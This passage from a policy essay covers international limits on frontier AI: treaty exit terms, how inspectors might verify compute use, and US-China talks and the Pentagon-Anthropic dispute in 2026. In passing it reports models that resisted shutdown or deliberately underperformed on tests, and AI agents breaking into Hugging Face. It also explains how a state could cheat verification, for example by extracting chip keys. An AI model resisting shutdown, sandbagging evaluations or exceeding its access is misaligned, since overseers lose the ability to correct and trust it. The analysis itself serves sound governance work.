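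Finke's solution is a five-year agreement that leaves the exit conditions open at first. During those years, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

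He chose a four-month notice period because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. If a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to compete, members would need to be free to respond before its data centre was ready. The clause would also let a member prepare quietly, give notice and resume large training runs four months later. About seven in ten of the 86 agreements in a study he cites require longer notice.

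The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a useful comparison because it limited things governments could measure, such as the tonnage of warships and the calibre of their guns, and because it also covered ships that had not yet been built. Some members followed the treaty's wording but evaded its purpose. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

Domestic law also affects how long an agreement lasts. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has twice withdrawn from the Paris Agreement. An act of Congress with the same end date as the agreement would reassure China more than an executive order, which the next president could cancel.

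### Why a state is harder to check than a company

A national regulator can enter a company's building with the police, demand its electricity bills and protect its whistleblowers. A foreign inspector can do none of these things without the host government's permission. That government can also forge records, hide a site behind military secrecy and use its intelligence services to defeat the monitoring equipment. Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume such an opponent in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, so they are more cautious about many methods that would work well enough against a company.

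To find hidden compute, inspectors would track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, because few factories make the chips and developers are learning to train one model across several sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each would have 100,000 chips in total, the upper figure Barnett gives for a frontier training run, and no single site would look exceptional. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor fairly small data centres and prevent smuggling. In China, they would also need access to the country's own chip factories.

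**Chip location.** Inspectors could immediately start counting the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to check that none leave. A less intrusive method is for each chip to answer signals from servers in known places. No signal travels more than 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server receives the chip's answer within two milliseconds of sending its signal, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, but a government that extracted the key could have another device answer while the chip was used elsewhere.

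**Use of known chips.** A data centre could log all its work, and inspectors could repeat a sample of it in a facility that both sides trust. They would then add up the unexplained chip-hours. How thorough they have to be depends on the threshold. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and inspectors can account for 95% of their time. The remaining 5% would be enough for a run of 10^26 operations after about 19 months, or a run of 10^25 after about two months. Ten such data centres working together could complete the larger run in about two months.

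**Network taps.** Chips that are training a model together need to exchange much more data than chips that are answering customers' questions. A tap on the cables between servers can record this traffic for inspectors to compare with the work in the log. The recordings may contain trade secrets or parts of a model, which gives the host a reason to refuse. Scher and Thiergart consider limiting the connections a promising alternative. In their example, groups of 128 chips have fast links within the group and very slow links to everything else. The slow links can carry text answers but not the constant updates that a large training run needs, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

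Interviews and whistleblower programmes can uncover many kinds of cheating, including work that leaves no trace in the hardware. They are less reliable in countries where a witness's family would suffer for the testimony. Giving inspectors physical access can make up for much of the missing verification technology, so a government that admits them could join an agreement before better chips exist.

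Scher and Thiergart think verification is probably feasible even at short notice if governments want it enough, though most of the methods still need years of development. Engineers might need less than two years to design and test a secure processor that attaches to existing chips and monitors their work. That is a long wait for a country that slows down alone and leads by only months. National regulators could shorten the wait by using the same equipment on their own companies first. The cameras, logs and secure processors would need further hardening against a hostile state, but officials would already have learned how to run them.

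### What content filing teaches regulators

China has more experience than any other country of checking language models before launch, nearly all of it in checking their output. A sceptic could fairly object that this experience is useless for limiting capability. The staff of the Cyberspace Administration read answers about history and politics, but a capability limit needs people who can count chips, read training records and find out what a model can do even if it deliberately underperforms in tests. The filing register also omits the unreleased models that matter most to an agreement, although it lists hundreds of specialised chatbots that matter little.

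The tests also measure the wrong thing for this purpose. A model passes part of the filing procedure by refusing to answer, but a model that refuses to help make a biological weapon may still be capable of helping. To test for that capability, examiners have to remove the refusals, give the model tools and run it on long tasks, sometimes for days.

The reply is that regulators can use the same administrative system for new purposes. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2023 that information control was a central goal of China's first three regulations on algorithms and AI, but that they also contained many other provisions. All three relied on the same register of algorithms, so officials did not have to build a new one each time. Officials now have a procedure that companies know, provincial offices that run their own tests, and the authority to keep a chatbot off the market until it passes.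 A regulator that can require tests for 31 risks could also require a test of whether a model can copy itself to another computer.

This reply is convincing about the administration but much less so about the science. Officials would not need to persuade Chinese companies to accept a test before launch, the point on which American legislators have met the most resistance. But they would need to recruit specialists in biology, hacking and machine learning, and to test models before companies use them in their own research. The commerce ministry may be better placed to begin, since its draft export list already includes questions about compute, size and agents' abilities. An agreement would then depend on cooperation between two Chinese bodies, one that controls content and one that controls trade.

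## Whether governments would use these powers for restraint

The American and Chinese governments both restrict AI models, but neither has yet limited how its own companies train them. Officials in both countries say they worry about losing control of AI, though so far they have acted mostly on worries about political speech, hackers and the other country.

Selfish motives alone could produce restraint. A ruling party that fears losing power, or a president who fears an attack on American banks, might slow AI without thinking about humanity as a whole. But the motive affects what officials restrict, whom they exempt and when they lose interest.

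### What Chinese officials say about losing control

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a MIRI memo last updated in October 2026, is the fullest collection of Chinese statements on the subject. On July 17, 2026, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had warned in January 2025 that "reckless competition" among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. In 2023, China's ambassador to the UN wanted to ensure that people could "press the stop button at critical moments".

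The newest version of TC260's safety framework, from September 2026, is more specific. It describes AI as starting to improve itself and warns that this process might become too fast for humans to control. It also discusses deception, disobedience and industry reports of models that resisted shutdown or deliberately did badly on tests. Amodei and the employees who signed the July statement gave similar reasons for wanting to slow down. A Chinese official could therefore cite a Chinese document to justify restraint.

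Some scientists with official standing go further. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, has called for attention to "existential risks" from AI. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments. Both help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

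MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt, chose these statements because they are encouraging, but none of the quoted officials proposes a limit on how capable models may become. Most ask for a global framework based on consensus, which requires nothing of China until someone drafts one.

China's institutions were also weak when Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) examined them in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. The Communist Party had called in 2024 for a system to supervise AI safety, and many observers expected the new body to test frontier models at home, but it mainly represented China abroad. None of the Chinese companies that signed international safety commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them, although other countries' companies had a mixed record too. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory had done more,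 publishing its own procedure for managing frontier risks and testing Chinese and foreign models, partly with software from the British AI safety institute. But Elmgren and colleagues concluded that Chinese leaders gave frontier safety a lower priority than development and growth.

That was in October 2025, and the 2026 framework and the announced life-cycle rules suggest that concern has grown since. The best reason to expect Chinese restraint is still the government's record with chatbots. It delayed Baidu's public launch by months because it feared what a chatbot might tell people. If Xi believed that a model could escape its developers, he would have at least as strong a reason to hold it back, and fewer people could stop him than could stop an American president. But he might instead guard the laboratories more closely without slowing their work.

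### Open weights and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Xi also used the July conference to promote open-source AI. Open models win foreign users and help Chinese companies make up for their shortage of chips, but promoting them is hard to combine with restraint.

The World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in July 2026, is part of the same effort to spread Chinese AI. Premier Li Qiang had announced China's support for creating the organization a year earlier, with Shanghai as its provisional seat. Elmgren and colleagues saw the proposal as part of China's growing diplomatic focus on the global spread of AI. Countries that join to obtain models and expertise will have little interest in restricting them.

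The organisation could still become useful for restraint. Its members could agree on common tests or a definition of an AI incident, and the Chinese government may find limits easier to accept if diplomats negotiate them in Shanghai. But the United States would be unlikely to let a body based in China inspect its companies.

China's lag behind the United States also affects which limits it would accept. A joint pause would freeze the American lead. A ceiling on capability would suit China better, since American developers would have to stop first while Chinese developers could keep working until they reached it. China could therefore oppose a joint pause even though it supports "human control".

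### Whom the export limits bind

One way to judge whether a restriction serves safety or national advantage is to check whether it also binds the country's own developers. If a technology is dangerous in itself, a government has reason to restrict it at home as well as abroad.

| Measure | Effect on foreigners | Effect on the country's own developers |
|---|---|---|
| China's draft export list | They need licensed transfers of some technology | None unless they transfer technology abroad |
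| US chip controls | China cannot buy the best chips | Chip makers lose sales; AI developers lose nothing |
| US order on two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Loss of access | Anthropic had to switch the models off for everyone |
| US delay of GPT-5.6 | Later access | Later full release |

By this test, China's draft list mostly serves China's own advantage. The controls on technology for generating malicious code are the best evidence of a safety motive, but the list would not stop a Chinese company from developing that technology for customers in China.

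American chip controls restrain capability, but only in China. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department tightened them again to include overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own supply.

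Someone who thinks Chinese AI is especially dangerous will count these controls as a safety measure. They look like containment to Beijing, because American developers can still use as many chips as they can buy. The controls can also interfere directly with safety work. In March 2025 Washington put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, on its list of restricted organisations. Scientists may still talk to the academy, but Elmgren and colleagues expected the listing to discourage them, since the legal limits of a technical conversation are unclear.

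### Washington after Claude Mythos Preview

When the Trump administration intervened over the hacking risk in 2026, it showed that it was willing to inconvenience the leading American companies, at least for a few weeks. This is the strongest evidence that American officials would restrain AI for safety.

The same danger is also an argument for developing models quickly. Bessent said in November that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against those models. An official who reasons this way may delay a release until companies have fixed their software, but will want the next model trained as soon as possible.

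Trump has shown little interest in slowing AI development. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. In September he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Bessent has left any slowdown to the companies. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he held OpenAI's management responsible and said the laboratories could slow their research whenever they liked. But the employees who signed the July statement wanted the government to act, so each side was waiting for the other.

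### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic wanted assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work. A federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation on September 25, 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

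*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the appeals court's majority accepted the government's main argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models made it a security risk. In August, however, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

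The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments should decide how their armed forces fight, and that a general cannot rely on a weapon its supplier might disable during a war.

The argument conflicts, however, with many safety proposals, which require developers to keep the ability to monitor, restrict or withdraw a model after release. If officials treat that ability as a security risk, a company that wants military customers has a reason to give it up. The dispute concerned the use of finished models, so it is only indirect evidence of how the US government would treat a company that stopped training new ones. But the government did use a security power against a developer that insisted on its own limits, and a company considering withholding a model the armed forces wanted would have to expect similar treatment.

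### The US–China talks from May to November

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. By then, a White House memo had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Fudan University (2026) nevertheless said the visit had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two governments.

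On September 20, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed on a formal dialogue about AI, with an emergency line for the two governments to report safety incidents to each other. Bessent told CNBC that he hoped to begin work on protocols for the main dangers, including rogue agents and non-state attackers.

China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue between the two countries and said it took place within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Putting AI safety on the same agenda as tariffs gives negotiators more to exchange, but a trade dispute could also end the safety talks. The current trade truce expires on January 10, 2027.

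Xi was in Washington from September 23 to 25. Both governments then announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical. The White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised another exchange "by November", while the Chinese text said "in November". The Associated Press reported no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Wu, 2026).

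On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and Chinese leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also notes. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan contained no commitment to slow AI development. A week later, neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

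Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. It is unclear whether officials held the promised November round of the AI dialogue as a separate meeting. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention one. In its only sentence on AI, Xi asks the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep the technology under human control.

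Trump said that he and Xi both favoured limits on AI, at least at a minimal level. When a reporter asked what that level was, he replied that they had not gone into definitions (*Trump: Kunstig intelligens blev drøftet med Xi*, in the Danish newspaper B.T., 2026). During the same visit, he rejected global regulation and warned that rules could hamper innovation (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, Euronews, 2026).

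Bessent announced the most concrete result the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed only that AI should not control nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's report does not mention the new agreement. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work.

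The agreement also resembles one of the limits the US government would not accept from Anthropic. The administration seems to object less to limits on military AI than to a company setting them.

The incident channel may matter more than the military promise for a future agreement on frontier AI. Governments that warn each other about escaped agents would learn about dangers they might otherwise dismiss, but they would first have to agree on what they must report. Neither government has published anything that makes clear whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing about the break-in at Hugging Face. Trump and Xi could clarify this in mid-December, when they plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

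### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

Other governments have tried to go further without the two main powers. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limit on risk, The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

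The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The governments that signed oversee little frontier development, so the companies' signatures matter more. OpenAI and Anthropic could begin exchanging alerts immediately, and regulators could later make the exchange a legal duty if it works.

On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on every country to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A year is less than half the time between Nixon's announcement on biological weapons and the treaty that followed.

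China could easily welcome Guterres's appeal, because it has supported talks on an international AI institution within the UN since 2023. Its conduct in those talks would be better evidence of its motives than another speech, especially if diplomats asked for inspections of Chinese data centres. The American answer was already fairly clear, because Trump had rejected global regulation four days before Guterres spoke.

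### Censorship and concentrated power

People who campaign for restraint might also help create powers they would regret. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for political stability as well as accident prevention. When Xi calls for monitoring to prevent "abuses and malicious use", he could mean using a model to make a virus or to organise a protest. A foreign government that helped China monitor AI for safety might end up helping Chinese censors.

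The danger exists in democracies too. An official who can suspend a model because it is good at hacking can also threaten a company whose chatbot criticises the president. Even if the official never carries out the threat, a developer that depends on quick approval may change the chatbot's answers without being told to.

Legislators can reduce this danger by limiting capability without regulating speech. A cap on training compute applies before a model is used, and inspectors can enforce it by counting chips and examining training records, without reading users' conversations. A law could cover only training runs above 10^26 operations, which few companies can afford, and forbid officials to use the information inspectors collect for anything except enforcing the cap. Under an international agreement on such caps, China could keep its censorship and the United States could keep its protections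 for speech, without either endorsing the other's rules.

Speech and capability are harder to separate when a limit depends on tests, because examiners checking whether a model can help make a biological weapon, for example, have to judge what it writes about biology. A short list of grave harms, like the one in California's SB 53, gives examiners less room for abuse than a general ban on harmful output would.

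Careful drafting does less to prevent a concentration of power. If a cap stopped most developers, the companies and governments that already had the strongest models would face fewer challengers. An exemption for military projects would make this worse, because the state could keep building what it had banned for everyone else. Legislators could apply the cap to government projects and open them to outside inspectors, but armed forces would resist this more than almost any other condition.

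Legal protections also depend on courts that will enforce them against the government. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two American courts and won in one. A Chinese developer in a similar dispute would have to take its case to judges who answer to the Communist Party.
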